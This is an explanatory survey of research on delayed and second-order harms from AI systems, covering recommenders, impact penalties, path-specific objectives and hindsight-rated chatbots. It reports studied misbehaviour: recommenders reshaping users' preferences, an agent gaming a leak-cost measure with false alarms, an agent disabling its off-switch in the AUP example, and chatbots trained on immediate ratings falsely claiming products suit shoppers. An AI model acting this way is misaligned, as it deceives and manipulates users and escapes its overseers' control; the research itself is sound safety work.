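A recommender that earns reward for predicting clicks can improve by learning what its users like or by making their tastes more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data that an algorithm causes by its own behaviour. It calls the incentive to cause such changes hidden if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist. A different training method can lead the algorithm to act on that incentive, so a recommender that seemed harmless may start to change its users after an apparently routine update.

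Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting these changes before anyone deploys the recommender:

1. Train a neural network on past records to estimate each user's current preferences from what the system showed and what the user chose.
2. Simulate the user's choices under the new recommender. Feed each simulated choice back into the network to predict how preferences will develop.
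3. Compare the result with a "safe shift", meaning a change that the designer trusts. The user's preferences might stay as they were, or drift as they would if the recommendations were random.

The measure of harm is the user's engagement with the chosen items, minus the engagement the same items would have had under the safe shift. Suppose a user's interest in political videos would drift from 0.3 to 0.4 with random recommendations, but the new recommender raises it to 0.9. Each political video the user then chooses adds 0.5 to the measure. A designer can subtract the measure from the reward during training.

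Carroll and colleagues tested the approach on simulated users. By their measure, a recommender trained for long-run engagement was 35% worse than a short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender was trained to improve this measure, so its lead is unsurprising. The learned user model also predicted preference changes almost as well as the simulator's true rules did, which is a more useful result. However, the method assumes that the designer already knows how users choose from a list, given their preferences.

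The short-sighted recommender also drew users' preferences towards one point, though less than the long-run one did. A short horizon therefore reduces the incentive to change people but doesn't prevent the change. The designer faces a conflict, because counting late harm requires a long horizon, which also increases the agent's incentive to influence people.

### When influencing people is cheaper than preventing harm

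Adding people's reactions to the model can make this problem worse. Suppose the plant has ten leaks a year, the cost is the number of leaks that operators report, and the budget is four. The agent can meet the budget by paying for better maintenance or by setting off so many false alarms that operators stop reporting most leaks.

| Action | Reward given up | Leaks | Share reported | Measured cost |
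| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Better maintenance | 3 | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| False alarms | 1 | 10 | 20% | 2 |

Both actions meet the budget, and false alarms are cheaper. An agent that assumed a fixed reporting rate would choose maintenance, because it would expect false alarms to leave the cost at 8. Once the model includes how alarms affect operators, the agent can plan to exploit that effect. Leak sensors would solve the problem here, but for a harm such as distress or loss of trust, the designer often has to rely on what people report.

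In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the state delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as with a person's political beliefs. They propose removing the agent's incentive to influence delicate parts of the state. Leaving these beliefs out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive, because changing them can still help the agent earn reward in other ways. An informal test for such an incentive, given in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), is to imagine that the agent could choose its effect on a variable separately from its other effects. If that choice would matter to the agent, it has an incentive to control the variable.

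A path-specific objective removes the incentive by changing how the agent evaluates its actions:

1. The designer decides which variables z are delicate and chooses a default action or policy.
2. A simulator predicts how z would develop under the default.
3. For each possible action, the simulator predicts the return if everything else responds to that action while z develops as it would under the default.
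4. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted return. At the next step, it repeats the process from the actual state.

In the plant, z is the operators' reporting rate, which stays at 80% under the default of no false alarms and no maintenance. The calculated cost is therefore 8 for false alarms and 4 for maintenance, so only maintenance meets the budget.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10. With a path-specific objective, the agent evaluates the short way as though the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because the method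 removes only the incentive to get the person out of the way.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the recommender simulation of Krueger and colleagues, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever the system shows them, and users who click on articles visit more often. The training procedure periodically replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which favours recommenders that have made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service. Over 100 runs, three versions of the method reduced the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time.

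The preferences still changed. Even random recommendations shifted them somewhat, and accurate ones shifted them faster by showing users the same topics repeatedly. Krueger and colleagues' remedy moves each recommender to different users at every step, so that the recommender benefits less from the changes it causes. In this test, the remedy reduced the shift at first. By the end it had increased the shift, because it made the recommendations more accurate.

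### What path-specific objectives give up

The method ignores harm that passes through a delicate variable, though that harm is often the second-order cost the designer wanted to count. Suppose the designer of the reminder app treats the patient's willingness to respond as delicate. The agent then evaluates a midday message as though it had no effect on that willingness, so the message appears to gain 0.25 with no later loss. The agent sends it every day, which tires the patient out even though the agent has no incentive to do so, and total responses fall from 30.3 to 24.6.

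Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people encounter many competing influences. A patient's tolerance for notifications clearly isn't stable in this sense. They also point out that one example can show that a system is unstable, but proving that a system is stable remains an open problem.

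A designer could treat some reactions as delicate and count others in full. In the plant, the operators' reporting rate would be delicate, while their willingness to inspect would remain part of the ordinary state. But both may depend on how much the operators trust the agent's alarms, in which case the designer can't separate them cleanly.

Another option is to evaluate each action twice, once with people's predicted reactions and once with their default reactions, and use the worse result. This would reject both the midday message and the false alarms. The agent would still have some incentive to influence people, because it could prevent a predicted bad reaction by persuading them to tolerate the harm.

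Path-specific objectives also depend heavily on a simulator. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the quantity that the agent maximises, because it combines the world's response to one action with people's response to another. A simulator can calculate it, but the designer first has to draw the right causal graph and observe enough of the delicate state, and both are hard when that state is someone's beliefs.

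### Uncertain reactions and disputed harms

All these methods need a model of how people react, and a modest error in that model can reverse the decision. Suppose an extra midday message gains 0.25 of a response. If each notification lowers the response rate by 2%, the message also loses 0.6 of a response, so it does more harm than good. If each notification lowers the rate by 0.5%, the loss is 0.24, slightly less than the gain. The effect of a single message is so small that an experiment would need about 5,000 patients in each group to have even a 50% chance of detecting the 2% fall.

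The model is least reliable when a new policy differs most from earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues note that their network learns from users' histories under old recommenders but must predict reactions to histories that only the new one would produce. They hope that data from many different recommenders will help. Even so, a designer who leaves reactions out because the model is uncertain assumes that people won't react at all, which is usually a worse estimate than the model's.

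Even a designer who could predict people's reactions perfectly would have to decide which ones count as harm. Suppose the plant's agent publishes accurate reports of its leaks, and the neighbours protest and the regulator fines the owner as a result. If the cost function includes protests and fines, the agent learns to conceal leaks, but if it includes no reactions, the agent isn't penalised for frightening people with false reports. The designer has to distinguish justified reactions from damage that the agent caused, because the transition probabilities don't contain that information.

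The studies make such judgements too, sometimes only implicitly. Carroll and colleagues' random-recommendation baseline would flag a user who comes to love chess as readily as one who becomes absorbed in conspiracy theories. They accept that their measure will penalise some harmless changes. In the main lending model, an applicant's score doesn't fall when the bank refuses a loan, so a bank that lends to nobody does no harm. Liu, Dean and colleagues describe a simple way to add a cost of refusal, but someone still has to decide how large to make it.

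According to Farquhar and colleagues, choosing which variables are delicate is a complicated ethical decision. The company that runs the system has a conflict of interest in making that choice. A recommender's owner, for example, profits from engagement, which a cost on changing users' preferences would limit. Users, patients and borrowers have a strong claim to a say in the decision, and they may also notice reactions that the designer's model leaves out.

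## Penalising side effects that the cost function does not list

Every method described so far limits a harm that somebody has named. The plant's cost function covers only leaks, so an agent can stay within its budget while it corrodes a pipe or wears out a pump. These are side effects, changes that the task did not require and the cost function may not include. Nobody can list them all, because each action has many effects and a designer thinks of only a few in advance. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, point out that a complete set of constraints, like a complete reward function, is difficult to write.

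An impact penalty avoids the list by charging the agent for changing the world at all. At each step, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates two design choices in this formula. The baseline s′ is the state with which the designer compares the agent's state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference.

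The weight β determines how much reward a change must bring to outweigh its penalty. Breaking a vase to save a few steps and breaking eggs to make an omelette are both irreversible, so a strict ban on irreversible changes would forbid both. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few steps but not the reward for the omelette.

The deviation can also serve as the cost in a CMDP. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that the weight on the deviation then acts as the Lagrange multiplier. However, the designer would need to set a budget for deviation, and a plant manager who can say how many leaks are acceptable may have no idea how much deviation to allow.

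### Baselines, interference and offsetting

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. Penalising those changes can lead to interference, where the agent stops a change that it did not cause. In one of the gridworlds (small grid-based simulations) that Krakovna and colleagues used, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so under two of the three deviation measures the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent it from being eaten.

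The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. However, this baseline can encourage offsetting, where the agent undoes the good effects of its own task. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. To avoid being penalised for that deviation, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

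*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent both problems. It compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing on that step alone. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase, on the step that earns the reward, and is not penalised for leaving it off the belt afterwards.

### Measuring the deviation

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

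R(x; y) = max E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, the maximum is over policies, and γ_r here is a discount factor for reachability. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which shows how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But it reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so after breaking one vase the agent can break the rest for free.

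Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state s in the set of states S:

d_RR = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Suppose a shelf holds three vases, the state records only which are intact, and γ_r is 1. The agent can reach all eight states at first. Breaking one vase makes four of those states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a penalty of 0.875. The penalty grows with the number of broken vases, but not in proportion. With a hundred vases, breaking one still gives a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all of them gives almost 1.

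Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of *Conservative Agency*, measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the largest discounted total of Rᵢ that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

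Here λ is a fixed weight. The idea is that damage such as a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer had in mind. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes this as a game in which a person tells the agent its true objective only later, so the agent should keep its options open until then.

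AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. However, the penalty also discourages improvements. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an impact penalty would discourage a chemical plant's agent from capturing carbon dioxide, even at no cost. If the penalty counts only the mass of waste, the agent may also prefer a small amount of toxic waste to a larger amount of harmless oxygen. To separate good changes from bad ones, the designer has to supply some of the values that the method was meant to do without.

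### Why a one-step comparison misses delayed harm

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is still intact. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent had done nothing on the last step, so the vase is also broken in the stepwise baseline. Comparing only present states therefore never penalises the drop.

AUP accounts for effects further in the future because Q_i includes future rewards, but it assumes the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step onwards. *Conservative Agency* illustrates the consequence with an off-switch example. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on, and γ is 0.99.

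- If the agent disables the switch at step 1, it stays on forever, with a value of 1/(1−γ) = 100.
- If it does nothing at step 1, an agent pursuing the auxiliary reward could still disable the switch at step 2. The paper gives this a value of γ/(1−γ) = 99, one step's reward less.

The penalty before scaling is only 1, and it would be 0 if the agent also earned the reward while it waited. But an agent that leaves the switch alone actually shuts down and has a value of 0, so comparing with that outcome would give a penalty of 100.

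An inaction rollout restores the larger penalty by simulating what happens if the agent does nothing more:

1. Simulate disabling the switch and then doing nothing. The agent is still on, with a value of 100.
2. Simulate doing nothing at both steps. The agent has shut down, with a value of 0.
3. Use the difference between these final values, 100, as the penalty.

The same problem can arise over a much longer delay. Suppose the plant's agent opens a bypass valve to save energy, which sends corrosive fluid through a pipe. If the valve stays open, the pipe bursts 300 steps later, and closing the valve prevents this only in the first 250 steps. The cost function does not include the pipe, but one auxiliary reward happens to be 1 for every step the pipe is intact.

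| Length of inaction rollout | Value after opening the valve | Value after doing nothing | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 steps | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 250 steps | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 275 steps | 22 | 100 | 78 |
| 300 steps | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The value stays at 100 up to step 250 because an agent that cared about the pipe could still close the valve. The rollout has to pass the point at which the burst becomes unavoidable, though it doesn't have to reach the burst itself. A designer who has never thought about the pipe can't know that this takes 251 steps. Naiff and Goel (2023) list the length of the rollout as one of the main difficulties with the method in *Low-impact agency*, their review of impact measures.

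### Where rollouts go wrong

A comparison at one future time misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the two rollouts at every future step. For each state, they calculate a rollout value

RV(s) = (1−γ)[V(s⁰) + γV(s¹) + γ²V(s²) + …]

where sᵏ is the state after k steps of inaction and V is its value for one auxiliary goal. This has no cut-off, but it brings back discounting. With γ at 0.99, the valve's penalty is 7.3 instead of 100, because most of the weight falls on the steps when the valve can still be closed. Raising the discount factor in this formula to 0.999 gives about 77.

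Inaction is also a poor prediction of what the agent will do next. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout allows no action after takeoff, so the penalty is calculated as if the agent could not prepare to land. At the plant, an agent might open the valve for ten steps to flush the pipe and then close it. In the rollout, the valve stays open and the pipe bursts, so a harmless flush incurs the full penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. That would handle the flush correctly if the policy reliably closes the valve, but early in training it may not.

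The opposite error occurs when inaction is dangerous. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drives a car along a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the rollouts with and without the spill end in the same crash, so the spill adds nothing to the penalty.

Longer rollouts create another problem in chaotic environments. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can eventually change the weather, which in turn changes who is born. If the rollout is long enough, almost every action appears to have enormous side effects, and the agent may do best by doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues discuss comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, so that random disturbances average out. They knew of no working method based on this idea.

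Some harm goes undetected however long the rollout is. In a comment on Vika's (2020) forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Turner notes that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's own values. The agent could not have used that vase for any of its goals. The same applies to much of the harm to other people described in the previous section.

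### Undoing a harm that is already on its way

Even with a perfect rollout, the agent has no reason to close the valve. It receives the penalty of 100 when it opens the valve, and closing it later does not reduce that penalty. From the next step on, the stepwise baseline already includes the burst, so leaving the valve open adds no further penalty. Closing it may even add one, because an intact pipe now differs from that baseline.

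In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show how a stepwise penalty can fail to prevent a delayed side effect. In their example, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, and then has no incentive to shut it. Krakovna also gives a more serious example. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further on. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to brake and would probably incur a penalty for doing so.

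The future-task method returns to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode. It adds a reward for being able to complete a possible later task:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^(N_i(s))]

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to reach its goal from state s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1−γ before that. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer put flowers in the vase, so it loses the reward for that future task.

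This basic version encourages interference, because the agent can keep more tasks possible by taking the sushi away from the person. Krakovna and colleagues say that an interference incentive exists if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. In their simplest example, the world moves by default from one state to another and cannot return. With γ at 0.99, the agent benefits from preventing the move unless future tasks in the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks in the first.

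The full method therefore also uses the baseline state s′ and replaces the last factor with

E[γ^(max(N_i(s), N_i(s′)))]

If a task is impossible from the baseline, N_i(s′) is infinite and the factor is 0, so the agent gains nothing by keeping the task possible, for example by stopping the person from eating the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes interference incentives in deterministic environments, where it also has the same effect as relative reachability. In a random environment, the comparison should use the same chance events in both worlds. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should not intervene on those occasions, but should leave the vase intact otherwise. It is unclear how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

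With the baseline fixed at the start, the pipe is intact in the comparison world, so the agent has a reason to close the valve. But this reason disappears if its task ends soon after it opens the valve, because future tasks are evaluated as if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and such an agent could still close the valve if it needed the pipe. Vika proposes a related baseline that restarts after each task reward, but according to the post, inaction rollouts are still necessary at the restarts and at the end.

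The older problem of offsetting also returns, because an agent with this baseline may put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding every state in which the vase is intact, instead of only the moment of rescue. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm in those states.
- Many tasks have no clear moment of completion.
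- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a short sequence of actions and compares the whole sequence with inaction from its start. The agent would then shut the door on its way out but would not try to reverse changes from years ago that other people may now rely on. In the valve example, however, the comparison would still not detect the harm if the sequence were shorter than 251 steps.

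### When doing nothing causes the harm

The filter example shows a different weakness. Skipping a filter change means doing nothing, so if the baseline is also to do nothing, the leak happens in both worlds and the skip incurs no penalty, however long the rollout. Under AUP, changing the filter may incur a penalty instead, because the healthy plant differs from the leaking one.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, so that the agent does not take responsibility for harm it did not cause. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, and point out that inaction is unsafe for any system that must continuously control something, such as a car on a motorway. The second view seems right for the plant, where maintenance is the agent's job. If the baseline included regular maintenance,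 the agent would be penalised for skipping it, provided the rollout was long enough. But the designer would then have to know that filters need changing, which is the kind of knowledge that impact penalties are supposed to make unnecessary.

### Results in gridworlds

*Conservative Agency* tests these choices on five small tasks. All the agents except the one-step version and the agent without a penalty planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. "Yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

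| Method | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP with rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, one-step comparison | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
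| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The off-switch result supports the argument for rollouts, since the one-step version fails there and the full version succeeds, but the delay involved is only two steps. Turner and colleagues found that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant events. That is much easier to ensure in a 20-step episode than in a chemical plant. They attribute relative reachability's failures to its inaction baseline and its focus on losses, and expect it to pass all five tests with their design choices. In the 2018 tests by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability with a stepwise baseline and rollouts did avoid both interference and offsetting.

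Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour. This suggests that the same damage hinders many different goals, at least in worlds this small.

The next table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode for the future-task method. In the last two tasks, the agent must collect coins without pushing boxes into places from which it cannot retrieve them.

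| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

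A reward for being able to return to the start fails once the task requires something irreversible, such as collecting a coin. The exact future-task method avoided all the side effects but ran out of memory with three coins. The neural network could handle that task, but it still caused about a third of the side effects that an agent with no auxiliary reward caused. None of these tasks tests the open door or any other harm with a long delay.

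### Larger tests in SafeLife

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that earlier work on side effects had mostly used simple gridworlds, where a program can often store a value for every state. SafeLife is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through a large grid and creates or destroys cells, and a small disturbance can spread long after the agent has left. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the test, says that impact measures such as AUP needed further research before they could be applied to large, changing environments.

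Turner and colleagues applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks in 2020. They replaced the many random auxiliary rewards with one, the output of a neural network trained to compress each view of the grid into a single number. They measured side effects on green cells, which the task reward ignored, by comparing the cells at the end of an episode with how they would have developed without the agent.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
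| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the last task, where the world keeps changing by itself, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. AUP's clearest advantage over the simpler penalty is therefore in environments that change by themselves.

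These results show that an impact penalty can work in an environment with billions of states, but they provide less evidence about delayed damage. The side-effect score combines immediate damage with damage that develops after the agent has moved on, so it is impossible to tell from a lower score which kind the penalty prevented. The penalty also used the one-step comparison without rollouts, so it had the weakness shown in the off-switch example.

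The designer also has to choose the penalty's weight carefully. Turner and colleagues raised it gradually during training to 0.1. A final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm. The agent can also cause damage before it has learned not to. In SafeLife, the penalty took effect only after 1.1 million training steps, because the auxiliary reward and its values had to be learned first.

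## Judging an action by its later or simulated consequences

A language model's reply usually does no harm until somebody acts on it. Bad medical advice, for example, may hurt a patient only after the patient has followed it for months. Yet developers often train these models on ratings that people give right after reading a reply. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly. Raters can take later harm into account only by guessing what will happen.

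Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for raising people's expectations. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot that admits this may disappoint the shopper, while one that falsely claims two of them are suitable can get a high rating if the shopper rates the conversation before the television arrives. The harm is delayed and second-order because it depends on what the shopper then buys.

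### Rating a reply in hindsight

Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), postpones the rating until the rater has seen an outcome:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which product to buy.
2. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result of that decision.
3. The rater sees the result and only then says which of two conversations was better.
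4. PPO or a similar algorithm trains the chatbot on these preferences.

The main test was a simulated shop with three versions of each product, and only the chatbot could see their features. A large language model served as the shopper, the rater and the world model. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its true utility, which is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature the shopper needs. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

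The table shows the results for one small chatbot trained with PPO. Satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training signal | Satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating in hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Rating in hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as the simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They were nearly as satisfied as the scale allows, but would have been better off buying nothing.

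Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, 100 per chatbot. Participants asked about features and prices, read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

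| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one had misled many of them. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss harm completely, but weaker evidence that simulation can reveal harm that takes months to appear, because the median session lasted just under five minutes. The outcome was also a true statement about one feature, which is much easier to supply than a forecast of a patient's health next year.

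### Errors in the simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors are less dangerous than a rater's. A chatbot's messages can change what the rater expects from a purchase, but not what the simulator predicts if it never sees the conversation. Training therefore does not reward the chatbot for making the simulator's errors worse. The last row of the first table supports this, since a small and less accurate simulator still gave a positive true utility.

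This reply addresses manipulation but not systematic error. If a simulator of the chemical plant does not model leaks, a rater who trusts it will approve every skipped filter change. In the shop, the world model only had to indicate whether a product met a requirement, so the experiment provides little evidence about simulators that omit a whole kind of harm.

The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in value between two policies is off by at most γ^(N+1)/(1−γ) times the range of the one-step reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 13.3 times that range for 200 steps and 4.9 times for 300. The bound shrinks with N only because later rewards are discounted, and a 200-step simulation still misses a leak at step 300.

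An accurate outcome can also mislead if it covers only the option the user chose. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models were suitable, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight feedback described the $950 one as the only choice. The shopper bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so the outcome looked good. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that shows the rater the results of all the options, which would expose the omission. But outside a simulated shop, nobody usually knows what the other choices would have led to.

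### Forecasting the consequences of advice

A shop has a small, fixed set of outcomes, whereas advice about a policy or a business can affect many people in ways that nobody has listed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, use a language model to search for such effects. Suppose a town council asks for advice on moving benefit claims online:

1. The forecasting model lists events that could follow from the first draft of the reply, then events that could follow from those, level by level. For example, the council might close its help desk, some people might then miss the deadline for claims, and some of those might fall behind on rent.
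2. It labels each event with a likelihood, a severity and a time frame of days, months or years. The search stops at a fixed depth, or when all the new events are unlikely.
3. For the most likely and most severe events, it names the groups affected, such as older tenants, and describes how each event would affect them.
4. The language model rewrites its reply using this feedback.

The search can require a lot of computation. If every event leads to four more, the fifth level alone has 1,024 events. Sun and colleagues therefore also train the language model on its revised replies, so that in everyday use it can give similar answers without running the search.

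Sun and colleagues built a test of 100 prompts on subjects such as education, work and relationships. The prompts do not openly ask for anything harmful, but acting on the answer could hurt someone, and the task is to recognise that danger. Sun and colleagues report that their method improved on the alternatives by more than 20%.

A language model generated the prompts, and people checked them, partly using a list of possible long-term consequences that a language model had also written. Writing that list takes reasoning close to the method's own, so harms that language models tend to overlook may be missing from both the forecasts and the test. The result shows that an explicit search helps a model find harms that another model can predict, but not how many real harms the search would miss.

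Sun and colleagues also compared replies on three existing safety benchmarks, using 100 prompts from each and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the share of comparisons that their method won. In the first three columns of results, the model Vicuna wrote the replies and GPT-4o-mini made the forecasts. In the last column, GPT-4o-mini did both.

| Benchmark | Vicuna, against step-by-step reasoning | Vicuna, against the best of several replies | Vicuna, against a debate between models | GPT-4o-mini, against a debate between models |
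| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 95% | 95% | 92% | 99% |
| SafeRLHF | 83% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| WildGuardMix | 61% | 52% | 54% | 50% |

Some of Vicuna's gain could have come from a different model's help. Forecasting seems useful even without such help (last column), though the advantage shrinks on two of the benchmarks. On WildGuardMix, GPT-4o-mini with forecasts won 50% of comparisons and lost 39%. Many prompts there hide a harmful request inside a long story, and Sun and colleagues think this makes the forecasts less reliable.

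The near-perfect results on AdvBench are weak evidence about delayed harm. Its prompts are direct requests for harmful content, so a model can recognise the danger without predicting consequences. The 100 indirect prompts are more relevant, despite their weaknesses.

### Implausible chains and familiar stories

Sun and colleagues classified the errors they found in their forecasts, and 72% were causal, meaning that an event did not plausibly follow from the one before. This is a share of the errors, so it doesn't measure how often the forecasts were wrong.

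A chain of events can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each of five events has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has only a 33% chance of happening. A model that treats the final event as probable may refuse harmless requests. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not properly represent this uncertainty, and say that the probabilities are hard to estimate well.

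Forecasts may also favour stories that appear often in the training data. Sun and colleagues tested their method on a disguised version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a user asks how to write software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine. The model's first reply explained how to do it. The simulator then predicted an investigation and a public outcry, and the revised reply advised against the plan. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that the simulator can capture real outcomes, and say they removed the names and the year so that the model could not recall the case.

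However, the scheme is so distinctive that a model could easily recognise it without a name. This example therefore can't show whether the model predicted the consequences or remembered them. Sun and colleagues regard broad training data as a strength because it contains more experience than any one person has. That argument is reasonable for harms that people have often written about, such as fraud investigations, but it is much less reassuring for a new chemical process whose filters have never failed.

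### Do models use forecasts well?

A correct forecast helps only if the model acts on it. Sun and colleagues describe one failure in which a user planning to rob a shop asked how long to keep the getaway driver waiting. The forecast correctly identified the people the robbery would harm. The revised reply urged the user to reconsider, but then recommended keeping the driver's wait as short as possible.

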